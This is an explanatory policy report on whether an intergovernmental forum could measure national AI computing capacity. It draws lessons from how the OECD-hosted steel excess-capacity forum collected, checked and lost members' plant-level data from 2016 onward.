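# Could an intergovernmental forum track the global buildout of AI computing capacity?

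## What a capacity-monitoring forum does, and what AI compute capacity means

A capacity-monitoring forum is a standing body in which governments share and discuss data on how much of something their economies can produce or run. The best-known example is the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, which grew out of a 2016 call by leaders of the G20 group of large economies for action on a worldwide glut of steel mills. Related bodies pool figures on grain stocks and oil. Most of these bodies cannot carry out inspections. Governments submit their own numbers, a small staff makes them comparable, and officials discuss them, publish them, or both.

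AI compute capacity is the stock of specialised chips, installed in data centres, that can train AI models or run them for users. Companies are adding to it very fast, but no country had data on its national AI compute capacity, or a targeted plan for it, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* in 2023. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, also supplies the steel forum's staff. One of its expert groups is helping policymakers develop a basic framework for measuring compute country by country, according to the OECD's *AI Compute* overview.

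### How a forum works

A capacity-monitoring forum first has to define capacity. Steel officials have to agree whether it means nominal capacity, which is the tonnage a mill could produce in theory if it never stopped, or what the mill could produce after maintenance and losses. They also have to decide whether to count a mill that shut two years ago. Data centres raise similar questions, such as whether to count a hall that has power and cooling but no chips yet, or chips in a warehouse waiting for a hall. Until members settle these questions, nobody can add up the numbers they send in.

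Next, the secretariat, usually a few people on loan from an international organisation, sends each government a questionnaire. The government has to get the answers from its companies by law, by survey or through a trade association. For AI chips, a few companies matter most. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry from public evidence, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The secretariat then converts units, lines up reporting periods, chases missing answers and fills gaps with its own estimates from public and commercial sources (desk research). Members meet to question one another about the results. Finally, the forum publishes some of the data, often giving only national totals and withholding figures for individual sites.

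A forum would remove some of the obstacles to collecting compute data, but not all of them. *Compute*, a 2025 World Bank chapter, attributes the scarcity of national figures to several causes: companies guard details of their infrastructure as trade secrets, countries lack a common reporting standard, and governments may withhold information on security grounds. A forum exists to supply such a standard, and it can also ease the worry about trade secrets by publishing totals. But a government that treats its chip count as a strategic secret can decline to report it, and a forum without legal powers can do little beyond pointing out the omission.

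### Three jobs that need different evidence

Some forums exist to publish market statistics, so that buyers, sellers and planners can see supply and demand. Members have fairly weak reasons to lie, though their reports may be late or incomplete. A figure that is somewhat wrong in the same way every year is still useful.

Reviewing governments' figures is more adversarial. In the steel forum, members used capacity figures as evidence in arguments about subsidies and closures, so they had a motive to slightly distort their own. To check the figures, the forum relies on peer review, in which members challenge one another's returns and policies, and on reconciliation, in which somebody compares a declared figure with independent evidence and asks for an explanation of the difference.

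Verification means establishing that a declaration is true and complete, usually because a state has promised to stay under a limit. It requires independent evidence and often a right of access. For instance, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit sites to check states' declarations of nuclear material.

Verification tolerates less error than the other two jobs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) reports that the world's stock of AI chips has passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A market report could be wrong by ten per cent and still be good, but ten per cent of that stock is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. That is nearly as much as the whole fleet that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at the end of 2025.

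### FLOP/s, H100-equivalents and power

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures work done, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a machine can do each second. Engineers rate AI chips in FLOP/s because the chips are built to do arithmetic. The rating depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and roughly half that with 16-bit ones, because doubling the length of the numbers usually halves peak speed. Two governments with identical machines could therefore report, in good faith, figures that differ by a factor of two if the questionnaire did not specify the number format.

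The rating is also a peak, which chips fall short of in practice because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Newer designs have reduced this waiting as well as increasing raw speed. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forum that collected only FLOP/s would have missed a good part of that growth.

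H100-equivalents express the same speeds in a form that is easier to grasp. They are calculated by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. This measures computing power much better than counting chips. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, rose about 65 per cent by number, to roughly 800,000, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, as You reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The calculation also needs a rule for what counts as one chip, since Nvidia sells processors joined together in larger parts. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* from Air Street Press (2026), an investor's index, treats one of Nvidia's large racks as 72 chips. The unit has the same weakness as the FLOP/s rating it is based on, and the H100 itself is already an old chip.

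Facility power is the electrical load, in megawatts or gigawatts, that a data centre is built to draw. It is a practical measure because grid operators and planning authorities already ask about it, but it is only a rough guide to computing capacity. The table below shows totals for 100,000 chips of each of three types, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for a single chip. Power covers the computing hardware only.

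| 100,000 chips of one type | Peak speed, 8-bit | H100-equivalents | Power of computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | about 145 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 5.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 253,000 | about 209 MW |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s | about 66,000 | about 87 MW |

A megawatt of GB200s has about three-quarters more computing speed than a megawatt of H100s, so an operator that replaced its H100s with GB200s could greatly increase its capacity without drawing more power.

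A power figure can refer to the load of the computing equipment alone, called IT power, or to that of the whole facility, which includes cooling and other overheads. To estimate a facility's peak load, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Much of the IT power goes to server parts other than the chips, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that less than half of a site's electricity reaches the chips themselves. OpenAI gave its capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 GW without making clear which kind of power it meant. Epoch AI thinks the company much more likely meant IT power, and converts the figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

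Whatever the unit, a return has to separate operating capacity from announced capacity. The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, was the largest that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW of IT power. It is planned to reach 1,925 MW in 2028, when Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake it with 2,263 MW. Plans can be delayed or cancelled. Chips can also be delivered but not yet switched on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips at delivery, and they may start work anywhere from several weeks to half a year later. A forum would need at least four columns, for announced, under construction, delivered and operating capacity.

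The forum would also have to distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, which store files and run websites. For lack of a better measure, the World Bank compares countries by their secure internet servers and by the megawatts of their co-location data centres, where tenants rent space. The United States has nearly 40 per cent of the world's co-location megawatts but around 75 per cent of its AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, offers one possible dividing line. It counts only chips whose speed (in trillions of operations per second) multiplied by bit length is at least 4,000, and which are also fast enough for their size. The H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly a quarter of an H100.

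### Capacity is not use

Suppose a company reports 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, about the 16-bit rating of an H100. Its capacity is 100,000 × 10^15, or 10^20 FLOP/s. Now it spends 90 days training one model. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and if the chips average 40 per cent of their peak over that time, the work done is

10^20 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 s × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

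That total is the model's training compute. It is about three times the 10^26 FLOP that Ostrovsky gives for recent training runs of the most advanced models. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days.

The company could also use the chips to answer questions. A chatbot's reply takes on the order of 10^14 FLOP by Ostrovsky's figures, so at the same efficiency the chips could produce about 3 trillion replies in 90 days, or about 35 a day for each of a billion people. Or the company could run experiments, which use several times as much compute as the final training run at the developers Epoch AI has studied. In every case, even if the chips sat idle, the company would report the same 10^20 FLOP/s in its capacity return.

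Ownership data also doesn't show who uses the compute. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on, so a form sent to owners would record Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, and the developers would hardly appear in it.

### How big the buildout is, and how fast

Spending is the easiest thing to see. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Wider tallies differ from one another. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) puts spending by the 14 largest listed data centre operators at close to $750 billion, while the analysts TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, expect $957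 billion from only nine American and Chinese cloud firms. Nine firms could not plausibly outspend the 14 largest by $200 billion, so the two tallies must cover different firms or different outlays. Company-wide totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts of power in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Arnold counts over 23 GW of data centre IT capacity under construction at the end of September. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported in November that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, had identified 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW, and the IEA's *The AI and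 energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The growth rate also depends on the unit. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest single site doubles every seven months in computing capacity, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months in power. Power grows more slowly because each generation of chips does more computing per watt.

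Epoch AI estimates that the world stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If so, a figure from the start of that year would have been only a third of the actual stock by the end of it. Growth this fast is awkward for a body that collects data by annual questionnaire.

### Why governments might want the numbers

Energy planners have the most immediate reason to track the buildout. Power lines and plants take years to build, and the IEA warns that the peak load of data centres is hard to predict, because operators fill them gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. Financial supervisors have recently gained a reason too. Saxena (2026) forecasts in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that capital spending will take nearly all the operating cash flow of the largest cloud companies that year, and the IEA judges that the buildout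 now depends on capital markets. Lenders and regulators would like to know whether the sites behind the debt exist and whether they are becoming excess capacity.

A third motive is industrial policy, since governments competing for data centres want to know how they compare. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that delay matters more to investors than electricity prices do.

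The last reason to track capacity is that it could support a safety agreement. If states agreed to cap training runs at, for example, 10^27 FLOP, each would want to know who could exceed the cap. Under the worked example's assumptions, exceeding it would take about 320,000 chips running for 90 days. The parties would need verification to be confident that nobody had omitted a site of that size from the reporting form.

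## How the steel forum collected and checked its data, 2016 to 2019

When governments agreed to pool their steel figures, the industry had more surplus capacity than at any time in its history. In the report its members adopted in Berlin at the end of their first year, the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity (2017) put the 2016 surplus at around 737 million tonnes, with capacity of about 2,370 million tonnes a year and demand of roughly 1,633 million. Prices and profits fell, plants closed, and governments blamed one another's subsidies. The problem has persisted, and the OECD's *Steel excess capacity continues to weigh on global markets* (2026) projects a surplus of 745 million tonnes by 2028.

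### A mandate without inspectors

G20 trade ministers raised the idea of a steel forum at their Shanghai meeting in July 2016, and G20 leaders called for one at their Hangzhou summit on 4 and 5 September. The leaders asked the OECD to facilitate it and opened membership to all G20 countries and any interested OECD member. Thirty-three members joined, including the European Union and many of its member states. Officials approved the terms of reference in Berlin on 16 December.

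Those terms put all members on an equal footing and required decisions by consensus. A steering group of at most nine members included the eight largest steel-producing economies and the country holding the G20 presidency. Three members shared the chair each year. *G7/G20 and OECD*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), lists them as Germany, the United States and China in the first year, then Argentina, the European Union and India. So the United States, which complained most loudly about excess capacity, and China, which had built most of it, were both co-chairs while the forum was designing its questionnaire.

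The OECD's staff did technical and analytical work and organised meetings, "as requested" by members, who paid the costs. The terms gave the staff no power to demand figures or visit mills. The mandate lasted three years and could be extended only by consensus. That rule became important in 2019, when China and Saudi Arabia chose to leave, according to the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity's *Ministerial Statement* of October 2020.

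### What members had to send

The forum spent its first several months working out how to share information, and members then answered a questionnaire in three rounds. One part covered each plant's steelmaking capacity, process and owner, along with openings and closures. The other part had sixteen questions on policy, from targets for cutting capacity to export credits and the treatment of state-owned mills. The OECD collected each member's answers in a note on a password-protected website, and outsiders saw only totals and summaries.

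By November 2017 the forum had a plant-level database whose contents it described as "provided or verified by governments". A government could send its own figures or confirm figures that somebody else had compiled. "Verified" has a weaker meaning here than in arms control, because each government was confirming figures about its own country.

The OECD already ran its own steel capacity database. *Recent developments in steelmaking capacity* (Mabashi, 2018) set out its rules. The database records nominal capacity, before maintenance and yield losses, at the end of each calendar year. It counts only equipment that makes crude steel, so it excludes blast furnaces, which make iron, and the casting and rolling lines that process the steel afterward.

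A closure counts only if the owner has dismantled the furnace or made it permanently unusable, so an idled furnace stays in the total. A new project is "underway" if it is being built, or if the owner has awarded equipment contracts and secured a major financial or state commitment. Less definite projects are "planned". OECD staff who worked from press reports could not always tell whether a closure was permanent, and they marked some entries as unidentified. Data submitted by governments helped, because a ministry can ask the company whether a closure is permanent.

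Members promised to update their figures twice a year, with the first update due a month before the year's first meeting, and to meet at least three times a year to ask and answer questions about the returns and compare experience. When a government introduced, changed or dropped a policy, it had to describe the policy in detail and assess how well it fitted six principles that the forum had agreed, such as refraining from subsidies that distort the market and treating state-owned and private mills alike. The other members then discussed that self-assessment. Japan's ministry counted seven working-level meetings by March 2018, and METI later counted two ministerial conferences and fourteen lower-level meetings before the ministers' meeting of October 2019.

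Under the forum's principle of reciprocity, the only penalty for a member that withheld data was losing access to the others' data. This happened to South Africa, which cited legal reasons for not agreeing to share its plant-level figures with other members. The forum nonetheless recorded that all 33 members had provided plant-level data, so South Africa's figures apparently reached the OECD but not the other members. Its national total still appeared in the published table.

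Applying the rule to South Africa had little effect on the other members' data, because the country had less than half of one per cent of members' capacity. If China had also withheld its figures, the other members would have lost information on more than half of the total, while China would have lost figures that it could largely have bought from commercial databases. A rule of this kind gives small members a reason to report, but it gives a very large member only a weak one.

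### What the returns showed

Members' combined capacity fell 2.1 per cent, from 2,075 million tonnes in 2014 to 2,031 million in 2016. China had 1,073 million tonnes in 2016, or 52.8 per cent of the total. The European Union came next with 11 per cent, followed by Japan, India and the United States with about 6 per cent each. Over the two years, China's capacity fell by 55 million tonnes and the European Union's by 12 million, while India's grew by 16 million.

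The plant-level data also showed patterns that national totals would have hidden. Members closed 137 million tonnes of capacity between 2014 and 2016, most of it in China, and the great majority of the closed plants were privately owned. Most of these were no more than 20 years old, while the state-owned plants that closed were mostly over 30. This was useful evidence for members who suspected that governments were protecting their own mills.

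Returns like these can be checked for consistency. A country's capacity in 2015, plus what it added in 2016 and minus what it closed that year, should equal its capacity in 2016. The table applies this check to the figures seven members declared, in thousands of tonnes.

| Member | Capacity 2015 | Added 2016 | Closed 2016 | Expected 2016 | Declared 2016 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
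| China | 1,126,880 | 0 | 65,000 | 1,061,880 | 1,073,330 | +11,450 |
| European Union | 227,951 | 0 | 4,382 | 223,569 | 223,569 | 0 |
| Japan | 131,532 | 0 | 484 | 131,048 | 129,940 | −1,108 |
| India | 121,971 | 4,360 | 0 | 126,331 | 126,331 | 0 |
| United States | 111,775 | 1,450 | 0 | 113,225 | 113,225 | 0 |
| Indonesia | 10,939 | 3,050 | 0 | 13,989 | 12,139 | −1,850 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10,341 | 600 | 0 | 10,941 | 10,341 | −600 |

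The European, Indian and American figures match to the nearest thousand tonnes, but officials may have calculated one column from the others. Saudi Arabia declared the same capacity throughout, although it reported additions in each of the three years.

China declared no new capacity for 2016, but its total was 11.5 million tonnes higher than its closures imply. Mabashi's list of plant investments, which draws on commercial databases, includes eight Chinese plants that started operating that year, with a combined capacity of 10.9 million tonnes. The two figures are close enough to suggest that China counted these plants in its total but did not report them as additions, perhaps because they replaced older mills. Reporting additions would also have been awkward, because China had told the forum that it banned new steel capacity. The match could also be a coincidence.

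Peer review can catch this kind of discrepancy, whatever its cause. Another member could have compared the spreadsheet with a subscription steel database and asked about the difference at the next meeting. If any member did, the Berlin report does not include the answer.

### What members left blank

Governments gave fuller answers about tonnage than about financial support. The questionnaire's template had a section for loans, guarantees and debt forgiveness that state-owned banks, development banks and similar bodies gave steel companies on preferential terms, but no member filled it in. According to a footnote, that section was not mandatory because not all members had agreed to it. The forum worked by consensus, so a government that objected to a question could make it optional before anyone had answered.

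Other gaps were less striking. The questionnaire asked where the finance for new plants came from, but in most cases members did not say. Only 31 of the 33 answered the policy questions for regional and local government as well as central government. This is a serious omission because provinces and cities often support local steel mills.

The ownership data were also incomplete. The forum found that governments owned 495 million tonnes of capacity, or 25.7 per cent of the capacity for which members had named an owner. These figures imply that members named no owner for about 105 million tonnes. Members also defined state ownership differently. China's legal term covers any company in which the state holds a stake, controlling or not, while India counts only companies in which the government has a majority stake.

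The Office of the US Trade Representative criticized the report on the day it came out. It said that information on market-distorting measures in certain economies was incomplete and that the report set out no clear way of filling the gaps. It also disputed the suggestion that targets for cutting capacity had been effective, arguing that only removing subsidies would work. China was the only member with such a target, a cut of 100 to 150 million tonnes over the five years from 2016.

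### Furnaces that nobody declared

According to a note under the forum's capacity table, China's totals cover only companies with revenues above 20 million yuan, then about $3 million. This threshold probably left out little capacity. At an assumed price of 2,500 yuan a tonne, a company would cross it by selling 8,000 tonnes a year, a tiny amount for a steel mill.

A much bigger omission, unrelated to size, was China's induction furnaces, which melt scrap metal with an electric coil. They are cheap and quick to install but do little to remove impurities, so their steel can be poor. The Chinese authorities regarded many of them as illegal, and in 2017 China's planning agency ordered their elimination by the end of June. That April, the trade news service Kallanish reported in *CISA confirms extent of mislabelled steel capacity removal* that the China Iron & Steel Association had counted 119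 million tonnes a year of unofficial furnace capacity already shut, and that the central government was sending out inspection teams. According to Mabashi, China's industry ministry later put the total for 2017 at 140 million tonnes.

China's official statistics had never included the induction furnaces it was closing, and these closures came on top of its declared target. The furnaces' capacity equalled another 13 per cent of the 1,073 million tonnes China declared for 2016. It exceeded Japan's declared capacity and was more than three times the total fall in capacity that the forum's 33 members had reported since 2014. The forum's table of production methods, published five months after China's deadline for the closures, lists 93.8 per cent of China's capacity as blast furnaces with basic oxygen furnaces and 6.2 per cent as electric arc furnaces, with no induction furnaces. The accompanying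 text names India as the only economy to report extensive use of them.

The revenue threshold cannot explain the gap. The association had identified over 500 producers, so their average capacity was at most about 280,000 tonnes a year. A company producing even a quarter of that would have had revenue of well over 100 million yuan. The furnaces were missing because their owners were operating illegally and the statistical system did not record them. A government can report honestly and still omit an eighth of its industry if it relies on a register that the owners have avoided.

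For a compute forum, the size of the error matters more than its cause. The undeclared furnaces were about 11.5 per cent of China's true total. A country with 5 million H100-equivalents that missed the same share would omit about 575,000. The previous section's example needed only 320,000 for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 90 days. The owners would still have to connect the undeclared chips closely enough to train one model, which is difficult if they are scattered over hundreds of small sites, as the furnaces were.

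### Comparing the returns with the OECD's own figures

The forum could check members' returns against the OECD's database, which OECD staff compile by desk research, partly from government sources. The two sources mostly agree on China. For 2015 China reported 1,126.9 million tonnes of capacity and the OECD 1,150.1 million, a difference of 23 million, or 2 per cent. For 2016 the difference is 16 million. But China reported a slight fall in capacity during 2015, while the OECD's figures show a rise of 10 million tonnes.

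The differences are proportionally larger for smaller producers. The OECD put Saudi Arabia's capacity at 13.7 million tonnes in 2016, while Saudi Arabia reported 10.3 million. Canada reported 17.5 million against the OECD's 20.7 million, and Mexico and Turkey each reported about 4 million more than the OECD had found.

The close agreement on China could not have revealed the missing induction furnaces, though, because the OECD had left them out too. Its definition of steelmaking capacity includes induction furnaces, but according to a note to its country tables, the Chinese data exclude "illegal" furnaces of this kind and any changes in them. Two sources that rely on the same official register will agree about whatever it omits. Reconciliation needs at least one source that does not depend on the government's list, such as electricity use or satellite images of sites.

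Desk research also had problems. The OECD repeatedly revised its estimate of world steel capacity in 2016. SteelOrbis' *OECD Steel Committee* reported in September 2017 that the OECD had lowered the figure from 2.38 to 2.36 billion tonnes, and six months later SteelOrbis reported a cut to 2.29 billion. Mabashi's paper, which the OECD issued in December 2018, gives 2,280.7 million tonnes, down from 2,369.7 million. The stated reason is that earlier figures had omitted closures and investments. The final version also reflects comments from government delegates who had discussed a draft in March.

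That last revision removed 89 million tonnes, roughly the steelmaking capacity of Russia and about twice the two-year decline that forum members had reported. With the same estimate of demand, it also lowers the record 2016 surplus, which the forum had put at the front of its Berlin report, from 737 million tonnes to about 648 million. In June 2020 the OECD (2020) put world capacity in 2019 at 2,362.5 million tonnes, 1.5 per cent above 2018, which implies some 2,328 million for 2018. Yet *Latest developments in steelmaking capacity* (Mabashi, 2019) reported that capacity fell slightly in 2018, from a 2017 figure that the previous paper had put at 2,251 million. Only another upward revision of the series could reconcile the two.

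Revisions of 3 or 4 per cent are normal in a series built from press reports and company announcements, and they matter little in a market outlook. They matter more when ministers use the figures to judge whether a promise to cut capacity has had any effect, because the cuts were only 2 or 3 per cent of the total.

The revisions also affect the claim that the forum's members held over 90 per cent of world capacity. Their declared total was 86 per cent of the OECD's world figure when the forum published its report, and 89 per cent of the figure as revised in December 2018. The OECD also tracked Ukraine, Taiwan and Iran, which were not members.

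### Paris, September 2018

Ministers had planned to meet again in June 2018, according to Japan's trade ministry, but met on 20 September instead. TradeArabia's *G20 to discuss steel excess capacity in global markets* (2018) reported that working groups met in March, in June and on the day before the ministers. More than 30 senior officials came to the OECD's headquarters in Paris and agreed to cut capacity further where necessary, avoid making the glut worse and work towards ending the subsidies behind it. They also agreed that the forum would finish an assessment of subsidies by the end of the year, identify further reductions in 2019 and monitor new capacity regularly.

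The main participants gave very different accounts of how well the forum was working. In a statement published in Wired-Gov's *Steel* (2018), the European Commission listed "reliable and shared statistics" on production and capacity among the forum's tangible results. USTR (2018) doubted whether the forum could deliver at all. It complained that unnamed members had not kept their commitments to provide timely information, and that the economies most responsible for the glut had made no concrete progress towards market reform.

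According to Xinhua's *2nd ministerial meeting on steel excess capacity held in Paris* (2018), China's delegation replied that China had supplied all the available capacity data and policy information. The delegation also said that China was the only member to have taken concrete steps to cut capacity, removing about 120 million tonnes in 2016 and 2017 and resettling 272,000 steelworkers.

The pooled figures make it possible to check some of this. China accounted for 83 per cent of the tonnage that members closed between 2014 and 2016, which supports its complaint that it was making most of the cuts. But the European Union also closed 13.5 million tonnes, Korea 5.7 million and the United States 2.6 million, mostly without a government target. China's 120 million tonnes is a gross figure. In the OECD's series, its capacity fell by only 102 million tonnes between 2015 and 2017, because other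 mills opened while old ones shut.

In their Paris statements, the United States and the European Union did not challenge the tonnage China had declared. By then they were arguing about subsidies, on which members had submitted the least data and had not agreed what to measure. The global union federation IndustriALL reported that the OECD's Steel Committee, which met the same week, could not agree on which support measures distort the market. Better data would not have settled that question, because a loan from a state bank is a subsidy only if its terms are easier than a commercial lender would have offered, and members disagreed about how to tell.

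Self-reporting with peer review therefore worked best on the question that was easiest to define. Within a year, 33 governments, several of them in open trade disputes, had vouched for plant-level figures on the mills they acknowledged, and the largest of those returns was within 2 per cent of an outside estimate. Desk research alone would not have produced this, because a government has to answer at the next meeting for any figure it submits. AIST's *Keep International Committee on Excess Capacity Going, World Steel Chairman Says* quotes Kosei Shindo, the head of the industry's association, describing the exchange of information as "effective to date".

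The method was much weaker when a member preferred not to answer, because a large producer could tolerate the only sanction. It also could not detect capacity missing from the member's own records. The induction furnaces became known because the Chinese government decided, for its own reasons, to close them, using its own inspectors. Shindo wanted the forum to continue after its initial term ended in 2019, but an extension would need a consensus of members that included China.

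## Why China left the steel forum, and what the forum has done since

Ministers met in Tokyo on 26 October 2019 to decide whether to extend the forum's three-year mandate, which would run out that December. More than a dozen industry associations had asked for an extension, and most members were willing. China said that the forum had achieved its goal and should expire, according to the Gulf Times' *China differs with peers on steel capacity forum extension* (2019). An extension needed consensus, so China's refusal blocked it. Members also could not agree on a joint report, so Hiroshi Kajiyama, the Japanese industry minister who chaired the meeting, issued his own statement, Jiji Press reported in *鉄鋼過剰、延長合意できず* (2019).

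### China's case

China's commerce ministry published its reasons that evening, and the South China Morning Post reported them in *China says it has done more than its share*. The ministry said China was the only member that had set itself a mandatory target. It said China had removed more than 150 million tonnes of capacity since 2016, which it put at 114 per cent of the worldwide cut, and had moved 280,000 steelworkers to other jobs. It blamed the glut on the slump in demand after the 2008 financial crisis and argued that all the countries concerned should therefore share the work of ending it. It also said that China exported only 7 per cent of its steel and that its industrial policies complied with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

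China had argued along these lines since the Berlin meeting of 2017, where Li Chenggang, an assistant commerce minister, said that China had cut over 100 million tonnes of excess capacity since 2016. China Daily's *China calls for more global cooperation in addressing steel overcapacity* (2017) reports his remarks and adds that, according to data shared among the forum's members, China's cut from 2014 to 2016 was over 120 per cent of everyone else's. The returns differ slightly, showing that China's capacity fell by 55 million tonnes in that period while the other members together added 11 million. China's cut was therefore about 125 per cent of all the members' combined fall of 44 million.

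The 2019 figure is harder to reproduce. If 150 million tonnes was 114 per cent of the worldwide cut, world capacity should have fallen by about 130 million. But the OECD's estimate is higher for 2019 (2,362.5 million tonnes) than for 2016 (about 2,281 million, as revised in 2018). China was probably counting closures without subtracting new mills, as it had in Paris the year before.

The 93 per cent figure is plausible, but it is a weaker defence than it looks. China was making close to a billion tonnes a year, so the other 7 per cent was about 70 million tonnes, roughly two-thirds of Japan's output. Spare mills can also produce for export when demand at home weakens, as China's did. China exported a record 131 million tonnes in 2025, according to the OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying*. Its share of world steel exports rose from 19 per cent in 2019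 to about 40 per cent in the first half of 2026, as Silva (2026) reports in *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes*.

China had some grounds for claiming that the forum had achieved its goal. Japan's trade ministry said the world surplus had fallen from a peak of 700 million tonnes in 2015 to 400 million. But the surplus had started to grow again. SSINA's *16 Steel Industry Groups Welcome Agreement to Continue International Work* (2019) cites an OECD figure of 440 million tonnes, up 6.5 per cent in a year. A month before the Tokyo meeting, Xing Tao, an official at China's industry ministry, had said that illegal new capacity was appearing again and that supply had risen too fast.

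### The majority's reply

In his statement, Kajiyama acknowledged that the glut had eased but said the remaining surplus was persistent and needed more work. Jyrki Katainen, a vice president of the European Commission, said the EU would continue the forum's work for as long as overcapacity lasted, according to AIST's *Steel Associations Praise Effort to Continue International Forum on Excess Capacity*.

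The American position was more awkward, because the United States had doubted in 2018 that the forum could deliver but now supported keeping it. USTR welcomed the decision of a "vast majority" of members to carry on, but said that recommendations and shared information would not resolve the crisis without market reform in the countries that had caused it. The United States and China therefore agreed that more data would not change much, but disagreed about whether China had more to do.

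### A forum without most of the steel

The consensus rule let one member end the mandate, but the others could still meet. Kajiyama proposed an "open platform" for any interested G20 or OECD country, and 31 of the 33 members backed further work. China and Saudi Arabia left, and India stepped back in 2020. In October of that year, 29 governments, including Russia and Indonesia but not South Africa, approved a ministerial report. The October 2025 ministerial statement (Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, 2025) does not list Russia or Indonesia as participants. The forum now has 28 members.

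China, India and Saudi Arabia accounted for 1,210 million of the 2,031 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity that members had declared for 2016, so their departure left the forum with about 40 per cent of the original total. Its coverage of production has shrunk further. The founding members claimed to make over 90 per cent of the world's steel, but the 2025 statement implies that members made about 473 million tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of world output.

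The purpose of the forum's monitoring changed with its membership. Until 2019, members of the forum (GFSEC) answered questions about their own mills and subsidies. In 2025, ministers agreed to focus on "non-market policies and practices outside the GFSEC membership" and planned to collect information through research and consultations with industry and outside experts. A government that had left could no longer correct or explain the figures at a meeting.

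### What desk research replaced

The capacity figures in the 2025 statement come from "OECD desk research". The forum also issues a quarterly bulletin, which USTR says covers excess capacity, trade flows, new trade cases and export prices.

Losing China's returns made relatively little difference to national totals, because the OECD's own figures had already come within 2 per cent of them. The OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* still lists every major producer. It gives 2025 capacity as 1,135.5 million tonnes for China, 185.3 million for India and 2,445 million for the world. For 2026 to 2028, it lists 46.7 million tonnes of new capacity underway and 92.1 million planned.

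Desk research can also track a company's mills across borders, which is hard to do from national returns. Mills planned outside the owner's home country make up about 21 per cent of future capacity, and more than half of these involve a Chinese firm. A Chinese-owned mill in Indonesia would appear in Indonesia's return rather than China's, and only if Indonesia submitted one. A compute forum would have the same problem with American cloud companies' data centres abroad.

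The biggest gain was in tracking subsidies. In 2017 every member had left the section on preferential loans blank. The OECD now uses company data to estimate each firm's grants, tax concessions and below-market borrowing as a share of its assets. Relative to its assets, the median Chinese steel firm receives about 15 times as much as a typical firm elsewhere, and its rate has nearly doubled since 2019. OECD staff also counted 59 new provincial and municipal support programmes in China in 2025. Outsiders can read company accounts and provincial announcements even when a government leaves a questionnaire blank.

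These estimates still depend on a benchmark for commercial lending terms, and members had never agreed on one. The OECD can now choose a benchmark without China's consent, but China has no reason to accept the resulting estimates.

### What it could not replace

The OECD's recent totals have changed a lot. With two months of 2025 left, it expected world capacity to reach 2,547 million tonnes by the end of the year, according to EUROMETAL (2026), the association of European steel distributors. It later published a figure of 2,445 million. The 102-million-tonne difference is as large as the whole net cut the OECD recorded for China between 2015 and 2017.

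In November 2026 the OECD's Steel Committee reported total steelmaking capacity of 2,533 million tonnes for the first half of the year, which EUROMETAL describes as an annualised rise of 88 million tonnes. The earlier list had shown only 46.7 million tonnes of firm projects for the next three years. Either many mills opened that the OECD had classed as uncertain or missed, or the OECD recounted existing mills.

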